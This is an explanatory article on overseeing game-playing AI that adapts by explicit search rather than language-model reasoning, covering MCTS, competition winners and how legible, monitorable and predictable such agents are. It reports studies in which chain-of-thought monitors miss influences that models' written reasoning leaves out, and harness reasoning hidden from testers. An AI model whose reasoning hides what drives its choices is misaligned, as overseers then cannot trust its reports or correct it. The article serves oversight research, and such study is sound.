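# Overseeing AI that adapts through explicit search instead of language-model reasoning

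## What does it mean for an agent to be competent through search?

General game playing is the branch of AI research that builds programs to play games their programmers did not have in mind. A specialised player such as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, cannot play checkers, because its programmers did most of the analysis of chess in advance. A general player is given the game only when the match begins and must analyse it itself. The General Game Playing competition started in 2005 with board games and puzzles, and the General Video Game AI competition followed in 2014 with small arcade games. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, was released as a preview in 2025 and in full in March 2026.

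Developers have built such players in two main ways. Some programs search by trying out moves in a simulation of the game and choosing the one with the best simulated outcome. Others are language models, which reason about the game in ordinary text and then name a move. The two leave different records, which matters to an overseer, the person or monitoring program that has to judge what an AI system is doing and step in if something is wrong. If the systems that adapt best to unfamiliar problems did so by search instead of reasoning in text, what could an overseer read in their records, which kinds of misbehaviour could the overseer detect, and how well could anyone predict their next actions?

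The condition was not met on the best-known recent test. When *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the benchmark, the leading language models scored below 1%. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. The question now concerns hybrids that already exist and designs that someone may still build.

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, may build agents that rely on search instead of a language model. Its head, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it opposes building on large language models. The $5 billion company wants to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game players, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*.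 AlphaGo combined trained networks with a tree search, but a successor might not keep the search. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is an example of a hybrid. Given a sandbox in which to run code, it wrote its own maze solver, planners and search algorithms for the ARC-AGI-3 games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How much the player knows about an unseen game

An unseen game is one that neither the agent nor its builders knew when they trained or submitted the agent. The definition includes the builders because they could otherwise build their knowledge of the game into the agent. Perez-Liebana, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *General Video Game AI*, describe a simulated car-racing contest that ran for more than five years, in which the entries got faster but included more and more engineering specific to that game. Their own competition therefore runs the entries on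 a secret set of games, new for each event. The ARC Prize Foundation also checks that its games differ from one another. Its designers consider two games probably too alike if a single program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined end to end. These contests are meant to measure adaptive competence, the ability to play an unseen game well after little or no experience of it.

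In General Game Playing, the player may face a game it has never seen, but it receives the complete rules as text. The organisers write these rules in a logical language. One rule of tic-tac-toe, for example, means that a player may mark a cell if the cell is blank and it is that player's turn. Other rules determine the next position, when the game ends, and how many points, from 0 to 100, each side gets for an outcome. Nobody tells the player the game's name, but it can work out every legal move and every resulting position from the rules, so it can build its own simulator. It has a set time before the first move for this and any other analysis.

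In the planning track of General Video Game AI, the organisers hide the rules but supply a forward model, a simulator that returns the next state for a given state and action. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) explains that the language used to describe these video games lists the things in the game and what happens when they interact, whereas the General Game Playing language defines a game through logical rules. The agent never sees the game's description. It sees the score, its own position and the positions of the other objects, and it can copy the current state and simulate any action from there. It can find out that a monster is deadly by losing a simulated life to it. Most of these games involve chance, so the simulator gives one possible next state, which may differ from the real one. Perez-Liebana and colleagues give the agent one second to prepare and 40 milliseconds for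 each move. An answer that takes between 40 and 50 milliseconds counts as no move, and a slower one disqualifies the agent.

The learning track of the same competition gives agents neither the rules nor a forward model. In 2017, each agent had five minutes to practise on three levels of a game, and the organisers then scored it on two other levels. In 2018, they published the three games in advance and withheld only some of the levels, so that year's track tested play on unseen levels more than on unseen games. In both years, the agent could still see its score and whether it had won.

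ARC-AGI-3 provides the agent with less information. The agent sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and its only actions are up to five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. The standard instruction to language models says only that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win, so they have to discover what counts as winning. But the game does not advance until the agent moves, and reasoning or tool use inside the agent does not count as an action. Once an agent has worked out a model of the game, it can therefore search in that model for as long as its owner is willing to pay.

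| Contest | Written rules | Simulator | Goal | Time for a move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Game Playing | Yes | The player can build one from the rules | Stated, in points | Set for each match |
| General Video Game AI, planning track | Hidden | Supplied | Score and result visible | 40 milliseconds |
| General Video Game AI, learning track | Hidden | None | Score and result visible | 100 milliseconds in 2018 |
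| ARC-AGI-3 | None | None | Not stated | The game waits |

For a search program, planning inside a correct simulator and finding out how an unfamiliar world works are different tasks. A win on the planning track is evidence that the program can do the first well, but not that it could do the second, which is most of the difficulty in ARC-AGI-3.

### One maze, two agents

A maze small enough to check by hand shows the two ways of choosing a move. The agent starts at S, the exit is X, and each # is a wall.

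```
X . .
# # .
. # .
. # .
S . .
```

An agent that uses explicit search chooses an action by generating possible futures step by step and comparing their values, and an overseer can log this process. If the search agent has a forward model of this maze and never enters the same square twice within a simulated line of moves, it has only two lines to compare. One goes north for two squares and stops at a wall. The other goes east, up the right-hand side and back along the top, and reaches the exit in eight moves.

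To compare them, the agent needs an evaluation function, the rule or network that gives a simulated state a value. A crude one is enough here, so let the value be the negative of the number of rows plus columns between the agent and the exit, ignoring walls. The starting square is then worth −4, the dead end −2 and the exit 0. How far the agent can look ahead depends on its search budget, the time or number of simulations it may use for one decision. If it looks two moves ahead, north scores −2 and east −6, so the agent walks into the dead end. It still prefers north at five moves. The two lines tie at six, and from seven onwards the agent prefers east, which at seven scores −1 against −2 for north. The short searches go wrong because the evaluation function ignores walls, and a longer search corrects the mistake. Real games have far too many lines to list, so the usual method is Monte Carlo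 tree search, which builds a tree of moves and uses the average results of simulated play to guide the search.

A language model can read the same drawing as text. It might write that a wall closes the passage above the start after two squares, that the right-hand column is open all the way up, and that it will therefore go east. The text a language model writes before it answers or acts is its chain of thought. This one contains no values and hardly any simulated steps, but a chain of thought can contain both. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) describes a model trained on search trees in text form until it could expand and evaluate positions within a single reply. Writing the steps out seems to help more as problems grow. In the maze experiments in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a model that gave its route directly did about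 as well on small mazes as models that wrote out a search, but it fell further behind as the mazes got larger.

Some agents seem to plan without leaving either kind of record. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) use the term "explicit planning" only for agents such as DeepMind's MuZero, which runs a tree search inside a learned model of the game. They contrast it with DRC, a neural network that has no such model or search procedure but plays better when given more internal computing steps. Something like search may go on inside DRC, but an overseer who inspects it finds only the activity of artificial neurons. For oversight, it therefore belongs with the networks rather than with the maze program above.

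After the search agent moves, an overseer can have a record of the search that lists the simulated moves as a tree, each move's visit count and value, and the line of play the search preferred. An overseer who also has the forward model and the evaluation function can rerun the decision with a different search budget and see whether the move changes.

A language model leaves behind its chain of thought and whatever its harness has kept. The harness is the software that feeds the model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. For example, the ARC-AGI-3 agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) writes files of confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts as it plays. Other harnesses keep material that no outsider can read. One of the two harnesses that ARC Prize uses to test models preserves an "opaque reasoning state"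 between requests, which the testers do not see. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 earned its full mark with a harness of this kind.

### Understanding, detecting and forecasting

Legibility is how well a person can understand from the record why the agent chose an action. The log of the maze search is about as legible as a record can be, with two lines, two numbers and a rule that chooses the option with the larger number. If a neural network replaces the distance rule, the log becomes less legible because it still contains the numbers but not the reasons for them. Some developers avoid neural networks for this reason. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe a purely symbolic search program for ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of static puzzles, and call its reasoning "100% human-readable".

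*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility more narrowly, for written reasoning. Its legibility score, from 0 to 4, measures only whether a human can follow the text. A separate coverage score measures whether the text contains all the reasoning a human would need to reach the same output. The same text can score very differently on the two. A chain of thought may be easy to follow but uninformative about the final answer, and one in a foreign language may get full marks for coverage once translated. Neither score measures faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual internal process, because nobody can yet interpret that process well enough to check.

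Monitorability is how accurately a monitor can predict a specified property of an agent's actions from what it observes, so an agent is monitorable only with respect to a particular property. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) sort these properties by type in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. In the maze, an outcome property would be whether the agent's route crosses a forbidden square. A process property would be whether the agent examined the right-hand corridor before it chose, which a complete search log would show. An influence property concerns why the agent chose as it did, such as whether an arrow painted on the floor affected the choice.

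A readable text can still fail on that last kind of property. Bürger and colleagues had models diagnose patients in cases too hard to answer without a chain of thought, and compared how often a model reached the correct diagnosis with and without a particular detail in the patient's file. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the reasoning almost never mentioned that influence.

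Predictability is how accurately someone can forecast future actions or outcomes before they happen. Chung and colleagues define two versions of the task. Action prediction estimates how probable each possible run of the agent's next $L$ actions is, given its present state $s_0$ and present action $a_0$:

$$\Pr(a_1, \dots, a_L \mid s_0, a_0)$$

Event prediction estimates the probability that a given event occurs at least once within those $L$ steps. For example, it could estimate how likely a self-driving car is to run a red light in the next minute, whereas predicting whether the car will turn left is a question about its actions.

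An agent can be legible and still hard to predict. If the maze program has a limit of 40 milliseconds per decision instead of a fixed number of moves to look ahead, it might look seven moves ahead on an idle computer and go east, but only five on a busy one and go north. Either log is entirely clear afterwards, but an overseer who has read every line of yesterday's log cannot predict which way the agent will go today without knowing how many simulations will fit into the time. MuZero is harder still to predict because, as Chung and colleagues point out, it runs a new search at every step and may drop the line of play that its last search preferred.

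Conversely, an overseer can predict a program's behaviour without understanding it. Suppose a neural network with millions of weights takes the drawing of the maze as input and always makes the move it scores highest. An overseer who copies both the network and the maze can run the copy and see every future move without knowing why the network makes it. Chung and colleagues note that, in general, a simulated world that matched the real one perfectly would yield the exact distribution of an agent's future actions, though they consider that assumption impractical in most settings. The copy also predicts behaviour only in the maze that was copied, so if one wall moves, the overseer has to run the network again in the changed maze.

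## How does a search program choose a move in a game it has never seen?

The maze in the previous section had only two lines of play to compare, but a small arcade game with five actions has almost ten million possible sequences of ten moves. General Video Game AI allows 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Perez-Liebana and Gaina report in *Planning in GVGAI* that a tree search averages 480 simulator steps in that time, enough for 48 of those sequences. The main job of a search method is therefore to choose which few sequences to simulate.

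Most entries in that contest build on Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which dates from 2006. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) still calls MCTS the "foundational planning engine" of general game playing, although it uses language models to write new versions of MCTS's rules.

### Monte Carlo tree search

The program keeps a tree whose root is the present position and whose branches are actions. For each action it stores the number of times it has tried that action and the average result. It then repeats four steps until its time runs out:

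1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows actions already in the tree, using a formula to choose among them, until it reaches a position with an action it has not tried.
2. Expansion: it tries that action in the simulator and adds the result to the tree.
3. Simulated play: it plays on from there, usually with random moves, until the game ends or it reaches a set depth, and gives the final state a value.
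4. Backing up: it returns along the path to the root, adds one to the visit count of every action on the way, and includes the new value in each average.

The organisers' sample program stops each simulation ten moves from the root. In Aliens, a copy of Space Invaders, it runs roughly 100 simulations in 40 milliseconds. Because the tree always holds some averages, the program can stop at any moment and still choose a move.

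The formula in the selection step comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treat each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best average so far may miss a better one that happened to pay badly at first, while a gambler who keeps testing every machine equally wastes money on the poor ones. Their rule, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), selects the action with the highest value of

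$$\bar{Q} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{Q}$ is the mean result of the simulations that included the action, $n$ is the number of times the search has tried that action from this position, $N$ is the number of times it has visited the position, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The second term is a bonus for actions the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the size of the bonus, and with $c = 0$ the search would always choose the action with the best average result.

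When results lie between 0 and 1, programmers often set $c = \sqrt{2}$. If the results were independent draws from a fixed distribution, the probability that an action's true mean exceeds its score would then be at most $N^{-4}$, or one in 100 million after 100 visits. In a tree, the distribution shifts because the search changes its choices further down as it gathers results, so Kocsis and Szepesvári had to extend the proof to averages that drift.

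Suppose the search has visited the root 100 times and has three actions to choose from.

| Action | Mean result | Visits | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| B | 0.50 | 30 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| C | 0.40 | 10 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The search examines C next, although it would play A if its time ran out now. If C's mean stays at 0.40, the next twelve simulations all go through C before B's score overtakes C's. C's score of 1.36 means only that ten tries are too few to rule C out. It is not a forecast of how well C will do, because it is higher than any result the game can produce.

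If the overseer had forbidden C, twelve simulations of it in a row would therefore be no sign that the program was about to choose it. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that the number of times UCT tries each action grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the total number of simulations. A long enough search will therefore simulate every available action repeatedly, including harmful ones, unless the programmer removes them beforehand.

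When time runs out, a separate rule picks the move. Usually it picks the action with the most visits, which guards against choosing one that looks good after a few lucky simulations. Kocsis and Szepesvári's original program took the action with the highest mean, and some programs apply the UCT formula once more. In the example, the visit count and the mean both select A, but the UCT formula selects C. An overseer with all the numbers in the table therefore still needs to know the final rule to predict the program's move.

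### Four other ways to search

Random events are a problem for a search tree that stores positions. Suppose a monster moves at random. If the tree keeps only the first position that came up, the program may plan for the monster to step left when it actually steps right. If the tree keeps every possible outcome, the program spreads a hundred simulations over too many positions to learn much about any of them.

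Open-loop search stores sequences of actions without storing the positions they lead to. For a branch such as "right, right, shoot", the program keeps a visit count and an average result. It reruns the sequence in the simulator on every visit, so the average covers many different movements of the monster. However, a branch cannot hold a plan that depends on what the monster does, such as "shoot if the monster comes left, otherwise run".

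Open Loop Expectimax Tree Search (OLETS), which Adrien Couëtoux wrote for the first video game contest, works this way but doesn't simulate play to the end of the game. It scores each new state as soon as it adds an action to the tree. Where the UCT formula uses the plain average result, OLETS mixes that average with the value of the best continuation found so far, so one good continuation among many bad ones counts for more. It then plays the action it tried most often during the search. Perez-Liebana and Gaina write in *Frontiers of GVGAI Planning* that OLETS reacts well to nearby events but struggles in games that need deeper planning, and that it learns nothing from one decision to the next.

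In a game without chance, a program can look for a complete solution and then carry it out exactly. Best-first search keeps a list of the states it has reached and always continues from the one with the highest value. YOLOBOT, a repeat contest winner, checks for chance by applying the same action to the same state several times and comparing the results. If the results always match, it stands still and uses best-first search until it finds a winning sequence of actions or reaches a time limit. If they differ, it switches to MCTS. Return42, another winner, uses the same check to choose between A*, a best-first method for finding short paths, and random walks.

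Iterated Width, or IW(1), is a modified breadth-first search. Breadth-first search examines every state one move away, then every state two moves away, and so on, so the number of states grows very quickly. IW(1) drops any state whose facts have all appeared in earlier states. *Width-Based Planning for General Video-Game Playing* (Geffner and Geffner, 2015) usually defines a fact as "an object of this type is in this square", with extra facts for the direction the player's figure faces. A game with 100 squares and ten types of object has at most 1,800 such facts, so the search keeps at most 1,800 states, however many the game has. In the maze, the only changing fact is the agent's square, so IW(1) would keep 11 states, one for each open square, and drop every step back.

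IW(1) chooses the path that collects the most reward among the states it keeps, then plays the first action on that path. It simulates each action only once from any state, which is risky when a monster moves at random. Geffner and Geffner therefore try every first move ten times before the search starts and keep only the moves that killed the player least often.

Rolling-horizon evolution searches over whole action sequences instead of building a tree. The program generates a set of random sequences, runs each in the simulator, and scores the final state. It keeps the best sequences, combines parts of others, changes some actions at random, and tests the new set. When time runs out, it plays the first action of the best sequence. In the basic version, it then discards everything else and starts again, so the remaining actions in that sequence, like the simulations of action C, don't commit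 the program to future moves.

With 480 simulator steps, ten sequences of ten actions allow fewer than five generations. Twenty-four sequences of twenty actions use all the steps on the first generation, so nothing evolves and the method becomes random search. Perez-Liebana and Gaina report that using more sequences and longer ones nevertheless did better on average in 20 games. But Gaina, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing*, found that the best result in each game depended heavily on the configuration. This is a problem for a program that has to choose its configuration before it sees the game.

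### Where the values come from

All these methods need a way to tell a good state from a bad one. Their programmers cannot tailor an evaluation function to a game they have never seen, so they have to rely on what most games share. The simplest function takes the game's own score, adds a very large number for a win and subtracts the same number for a loss. In one version that number is a million, so a single loss in 60 simulations lowers an action's average by more than 16,000 points, which outweighs any ordinary gain in score.

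In *Open Loop Search for General Video Game Playing*, Perez Liebana, Dieskau and colleagues (2015) gave the same game-independent rule for valuing states to three very different searches (depth-first, tree and evolutionary), and it worked well in all of them. When programmers add to the score, they usually reward novelty or getting closer to objects. OLETS subtracts a small penalty when a simulation returns to a state the program visited recently. YOLOBOT finds the nearest reachable object of each type and tries to learn what happens when it gets there.

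One version of MCTS that Perez-Liebana and Gaina describe values a simulation by the change in score or, if the score has not changed, by 0.66 times a curiosity term plus 0.33 times a distance term. The curiosity term is higher when the simulation produces collisions that the program has rarely seen. The distance term is higher when the player gets closer to unfamiliar objects or to objects that raised the score before. In 250 plays of ten games, plain MCTS won 30.8%. Adding only the curiosity and distance terms raised this to 31.6%, and adding only a method that learned to steer the simulated moves raised it to 33.2%. Adding both raised it to 49.2%, probably because random moves seldom bring the player close enough to an object for the two terms to make a difference.

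A second version has the player leave a fading trail and gives a higher value to squares where the trail is faint. When the program kept this exploration goal separate from the score and searched for good compromises between them, it won 42.4% of its games, against 32.2% for plain MCTS. When it averaged the two goals instead, it won 29.8%. Exploration also hurt performance in Survive Zombies, where a good strategy is to find a safe place and stay there.

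Such additions bring the programmers' expectations back into a contest that was meant to exclude them. Someone who rewards a program for approaching objects is guessing that this will help in the unseen game. Perez-Liebana and Gaina acknowledge that familiar games influence the features researchers design, and that other games may need features nobody has thought of.

### Flat rewards and long exact sequences

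In Frogs, the player has to cross a busy road. The game gives one point at the exit and nothing before it, according to *The 2014 General Video Game Playing Competition* by Perez, Samothrakis and colleagues. If the maze were scored the same way, a simulation of ten moves, each picked at random from the open directions, would reach the exit about once in 85 tries. With twice the distance and twice as many moves, it would succeed about once in 4,500. Until one simulation succeeds, every action has the same average score, so the final choice is close to random.

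Frogs is harder than the maze because the player can also lose. In most simulations where the player enters the road, a truck hits it, so the average scores favour staying on the pavement. In the curiosity experiment, plain MCTS won 24% of its Frogs games, and adding the curiosity and distance values did not help. The version with the fading trail won 86.4% because the trail favoured moves to new places.

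More search time alone does not solve this. Perez-Liebana and colleagues describe an experiment in which Nelson gave MCTS up to 30 times its normal search budget across the contest's games. Its results improved only slightly, mainly because it lost less often rather than won more often.

Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, requires a long, exact sequence of moves. If only one sequence of 20 moves solves a level, choosing randomly among four directions at each move finds it about once in a trillion tries. The usual values give little guidance before the level is solved. For example, a program that counts collisions treats every push of a box alike, even though pushing from the wrong side can make the level unsolvable.

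IW(1) fails on such puzzles for a different reason. A state needed to solve the puzzle may combine a box position and a player position that the search has already seen separately, and IW(1) drops it because it contains no new fact. IW(2) keeps a state if it contains a new pair of facts, but its running time grows with the square of the number of facts. With one second per move, IW(1) won 191 of 250 plays of Geffner and Geffner's first ten games, against 108 for the sample MCTS. On ten puzzle-like games, IW(1) won only 44 plays, against 60 for the sample MCTS and 81 for IW(2), and extra time did not help IW(1).

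Rewards along the way can also mislead a search. Geffner and Geffner give the example of building a tower of blocks in a stated order. A point for each correctly stacked pair does not indicate that the program has to start at the bottom. A planner with the written rules can work out the order from them, but one with only a simulator must discover it by trial.

### A simulator that does not match the game

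Every method so far assumes that the simulator behaves like the real game. Pérez-Liébana, Samothrakis and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Robustness of General Video Game Playing Agents*, tested what happens when it does not. They ran six programs 500 times on each of four games and replaced the chosen action with a random one 25% of the time, in the real game, in the simulator, or in both. One of the programs, YBCRIBER, builds on Iterated Width. The table gives the percentage of games won.

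| Program | No noise | Noise in both | Noise in the game only | Noise in the simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample open-loop MCTS | 82.5 | 74.8 | 68.5 | 83.1 |
| OLETS | 89.0 | 49.8 | 40.3 | 63.8 |
| YBCRIBER | 89.4 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 77.2 |
| YOLOBOT | 72.7 | 53.7 | 49.8 | 64.1 |
| Return42 | 81.6 | 50.7 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| Rolling-horizon evolution | 78.1 | 53.7 | 42.2 | 57.0 |

All six did worst when the real game was noisy and the simulator was not. The program then plans a route past a monster as if every step will work, even though one step in four may go wrong. A noisy simulator did less damage, perhaps because a plan has to work despite some mistakes to score well in it.

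The organisers' sample program lost far less performance than the contest winners. Pérez-Liébana and colleagues suggest that its simple values helped, and that best-first search made YOLOBOT and Return42 brittle. The second explanation is doubtful, because all four games involve chance and both programs are built to switch to another method in such games. The performance of OLETS, which doesn't use best-first search, also fell by more than half.

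### Search traps

A search can go wrong even with a perfect simulator and a clear goal. Suppose a move in a two-player game leaves the opponent with 30 replies, of which 29 lose and one wins. If the program samples the replies equally and counts its own wins as +1 and losses as −1, the move averages 0.93. Its true value is −1, because a competent opponent will play the winning reply. UCT gradually gives more of its simulations to that reply, and the average falls. But if the opponent needs several exact replies in succession to win, the program may run out of time long before the average falls.

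Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, call such a position a search trap. A trap's level is the depth of the opponent's winning strategy, counted in half-moves (one move by one side). An exhaustive search that looks six half-moves ahead always finds a level-5 trap. Ramanujan and colleagues found shallow traps in roughly 12% of positions taken 47 half-moves into grandmaster chess games. Such traps are unlikely in Go, where the player with more territory wins and a game rarely ends abruptly.

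They then gave UCT as much search as the exhaustive method needed. On one chess position with a level-5 trap, it valued the losing move at −0.066, almost the same as the −0.056 it gave its top-ranked move. Next they started UCT inside the trap and had it examine ten times as many positions as the exhaustive search. It still rated level-5 traps above −0.15. UCT spent nearly 70% of its time following promising-looking lines deeper in the tree than the refutation.

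These experiments used UCT without a trained network. AlphaZero later excelled at chess by using a trained network to guide a similar search. A program playing an unseen game with only generic values has no such network, and it cannot determine in advance whether the game is more like chess or Go.

Extra search can make the choice worse. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) built artificial games in which they could set how often a wrong move turns a won position into a lost one. They proved that if every wrong move does so, more search can lead UCT to worse decisions, even with a perfect evaluation function. The proof requires an exploration constant of about 330 for a search of 100 positions, compared with the usual 1.4, so we can conclude little from it about ordinary programs. Their experiments are more relevant because the same effect appeared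 under a wide range of conditions.

To see whether real games are so unforgiving, Nguyen and Ramanujan used a strong chess program to judge about 20,000 positions in each of several samples. In 40 to 50% of the positions, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move lost the advantage. By 36 half-moves into the game, in most positions either almost any move kept the advantage or almost any move except the best one lost it.

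## Which programs won the competitions on unseen games?

Search programs won nearly every contest on unseen games that let entrants simulate the games. The main General Game Playing contest ran every year from 2005 to 2016. General Video Game AI published winners for its planning track from 2014 to 2018. Its learning track, which supplied no simulator, began in 2017 and ended in 2021, when nobody entered. These results predate today's language models, and a win shows only that a program beat that year's other entries under that contest's rules.

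### General Game Playing, 2005 to 2016

Players receive the rules in a logical language called the Game Description Language. Genesereth and Björnsson (2013), in *The International General Game Playing Competition*, explain that the language treats a position as a database of facts, such as which mark is in which cell. Chess has more than $10^{40}$ positions, too many to list, but the language can describe the game in several hundred lines, and tic-tac-toe in fewer than 50. All players move at every step, so in a turn-based game the player who is waiting sends a move that does nothing.

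A program called the game manager runs each match. It sends every player the rules, its role (White in chess, for example) and two time limits. The start clock sets the time before the first move, and the play clock sets the time for each move. Players usually get tens of seconds per move, hundreds of times as long as in the video game contest.

*General Game Playing* (Genesereth, Love and Pell, 2005) announced the first contest, which was open to any computer system and had a $10,000 prize. The contest later drew 10 to 15 entries a year. The preliminary rounds included one-player puzzles and games for two or more players. The best eight programs then met in a knockout of two-player games, with three different games in a typical match. From 2011, a program that lost one match could play on in a second bracket. Many of the games were variants of familiar ones, such as checkers on a cylindrical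 board or nine games of tic-tac-toe played at once, so a program could not rely on stored knowledge of the standard game.

The winners up to 2014 are in a list that UNSW, the University of New South Wales, keeps of the world championships.

| Winner | Developers | Won in |
|---|---|---|
| Cluneplayer | Jim Clune | 2005 |
| Fluxplayer | Stephan Schiffel and Michael Thielscher | 2006 |
| CadiaPlayer | Yngvi Björnsson and Hilmar Finnsson | 2007, 2008, 2012 |
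| Ary | Jean Méhat and Tristan Cazenave | 2009, 2010 |
| TurboTurtle | Sam Schreiber | 2011, 2013 |
| Sancho | Steve Draper and Andrew Rose | 2014 |
| Galvanise | Richard Emslie | 2015 |
| WoodStock | Éric Piette | 2016 |

The first two winners evaluated positions with heuristics, rules of thumb that their programmers hoped would suit most games. Examples are mobility (the number of legal moves a player has), the opponent's lack of mobility, and how closely a position resembles a winning one. None of these works in every game, so Cluneplayer used the start clock to play practice games and decide how much weight to give each one. This helped it win in 2005, but it lost the final a year later because of a badly chosen weight.

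CadiaPlayer replaced the heuristics with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) and won at its first attempt, in 2007. That year's preliminaries lasted eight days and included more than 40 games, according to CADIA, the Reykjavik University laboratory that built the program. CadiaPlayer scored 2,723.5 points, against 2,355.5 for Fluxplayer and 2,122.25 for Cluneplayer. Genesereth and Björnsson call MCTS the most significant improvement in the field and report that almost every general player used some version of it by 2013. Björnsson helped develop CadiaPlayer, but *Recent Advances in General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Park and colleagues, 2015), a survey of work from 2011 to 2014, also names MCTS and its extensions as the most influential techniques for both board games and video games.

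The knockout is a less reliable guide to which MCTS player was best. A program with a 60% chance of winning each game against any opponent would win a best-of-three match about 65% of the time, and three such matches in a row only about 27% of the time. In 2009, CadiaPlayer came first in the preliminaries with an average score of 70.2, against 67.0 for Ary. It then missed the last four on a tie-break, and Ary won the title. The second bracket reduced this element of luck but did not remove it. Draper and Rose (2014) report in *Sancho is GGP Champion 2014!* that their program, Sancho, beat Galvanise by two games to one in the opening round of the finals. Galvanise won the championship a year later.

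Once most entrants used MCTS, a program could gain an advantage by simulating the game faster. The rules are logical statements, and a player that works through them with a general reasoning program at every step is slow. Translating the rules into ordinary program code first can improve performance by orders of magnitude, according to Genesereth and Björnsson. The search method stays the same but completes far more simulated games before the play clock runs out.

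A program can also save time by detecting that a game consists of independent parts. Suppose a match combines two unrelated games with ten legal moves in each, and the program moves in both at every step. If it treats them as one game, it has 100 pairs of moves to consider at each step, or 100 million sequences over four steps. Searching the two games separately leaves only 10,000 sequences in each. Researchers had published methods for finding such divisions by 2013, but nobody had yet used them effectively in the competition.

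WoodStock, the 2016 winner, was based on constraint programming, which describes a problem as a set of variables and the conditions their values must jointly satisfy. Its developers' paper, *WoodStook*, describes it as a stochastic constraint-based player, meaning it also handles chance. *Woodstock wins the General Game Playing international competition* (2016), from the French laboratory CRIL, attributes the victory to Piette's doctoral research there. The organisers suspended the contest after that year, so WoodStock never defended its title, and a single knockout victory is weak evidence that its approach was better than MCTS.

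The organisers also held demonstration matches between the year's winning program and a human. The human won the first, and the computer won all the others through 2012, when CadiaPlayer beat Chris Welty. The programs could therefore beat a person at a game new to both, but one opponent a year is too few to tell how they compared with people in general.

### General Video Game AI, 2014 to 2018

In the planning track of the video game contest, programs get a simulator but not the written rules, and they have 40 milliseconds to choose each move. Each test set has ten games with five levels each. Before the deadline, entrants could try their programs on a separate set of hidden games and see a preliminary ranking. The organisers then ran the final versions on games that no entrant had seen.

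Perez-Liebana and colleagues explain that the organisers rank the programs separately on each game, first by the share of plays they win, then by score and then by the length of the game. The top ten programs receive 25, 18, 15, 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 1 points, and the program with the most points over all ten games wins the contest. A program that comes third in every game gets 150 points, which beats the 125 points of a program that comes first in five games and gets nothing in the others. Because the points depend only on rank, a program can win the contest without winning most of its plays.

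The contests took place at research conferences, whose initials appear in the table. A method selector, which the organisers call a hyper-heuristic, contains several complete search methods and chooses one for the game it is playing. A hybrid merges several techniques into one method.

| Contest | Players | Winner | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIG 2014 | One | OLETS | Tree search |
| GECCO 2015 | One | YOLOBOT | Method selector |
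| CIG 2015 | One | Return42 | Method selector |
| CEEC 2015 | One | YBCRIBER | Hybrid |
| GECCO 2016 | One | YOLOBOT | Method selector |
| CIG 2016 | One | MaastCTS2 | Tree search |
| WCCI 2016 | Two | ToVo2 | Hybrid |
| CIG 2016 | Two | Number27 | Hybrid |
| GECCO 2017 | One | YOLOBOT | Method selector |
| CEC 2017 | Two | ToVo2 | Hybrid |
| WCCI 2018 | One | YOLOBOT | Method selector |
| FDG 2018 | Two | OLETS | Tree search |

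Every winner used search, but MCTS did not dominate as it had in General Game Playing. Soemers writes in his thesis on the contest that programs using other techniques beat the MCTS programs in 2015, and that Iterated Width, the method behind YBCRIBER, did particularly well. He set out to make MCTS competitive again, and his MaastCTS2 won a contest in 2016.

MaastCTS2 adds several improvements to the organisers' sample MCTS program. It keeps the useful part of its search tree from one move to the next. Before the main search begins, it checks every immediate action and discards those that often lead to a loss. When a simulation ends in defeat, it looks for a better alternative before recording the result. It also checks whether the game involves chance. In tests on 60 games, the combined changes raised the sample program's average win rate by 17 percentage points.

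The two-player games add the problem of an unknown partner or opponent. Both programs choose their actions at the same time, and to simulate the next state, an agent must also supply an action for the other player. The organisers do not tell the agents whether the game is competitive or cooperative. ToVo2, which won two of the four two-player contests, assumes that the other player moves at random. It combines MCTS with a learning rule that updates the value of every state along a simulated line of play, and after each search it discards half of what it has learned. Its success suggests that a crude model of the other player was enough against the entries of those years, but doesn't show that the model would work against an opponent who knew about it.

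### How often the champions won

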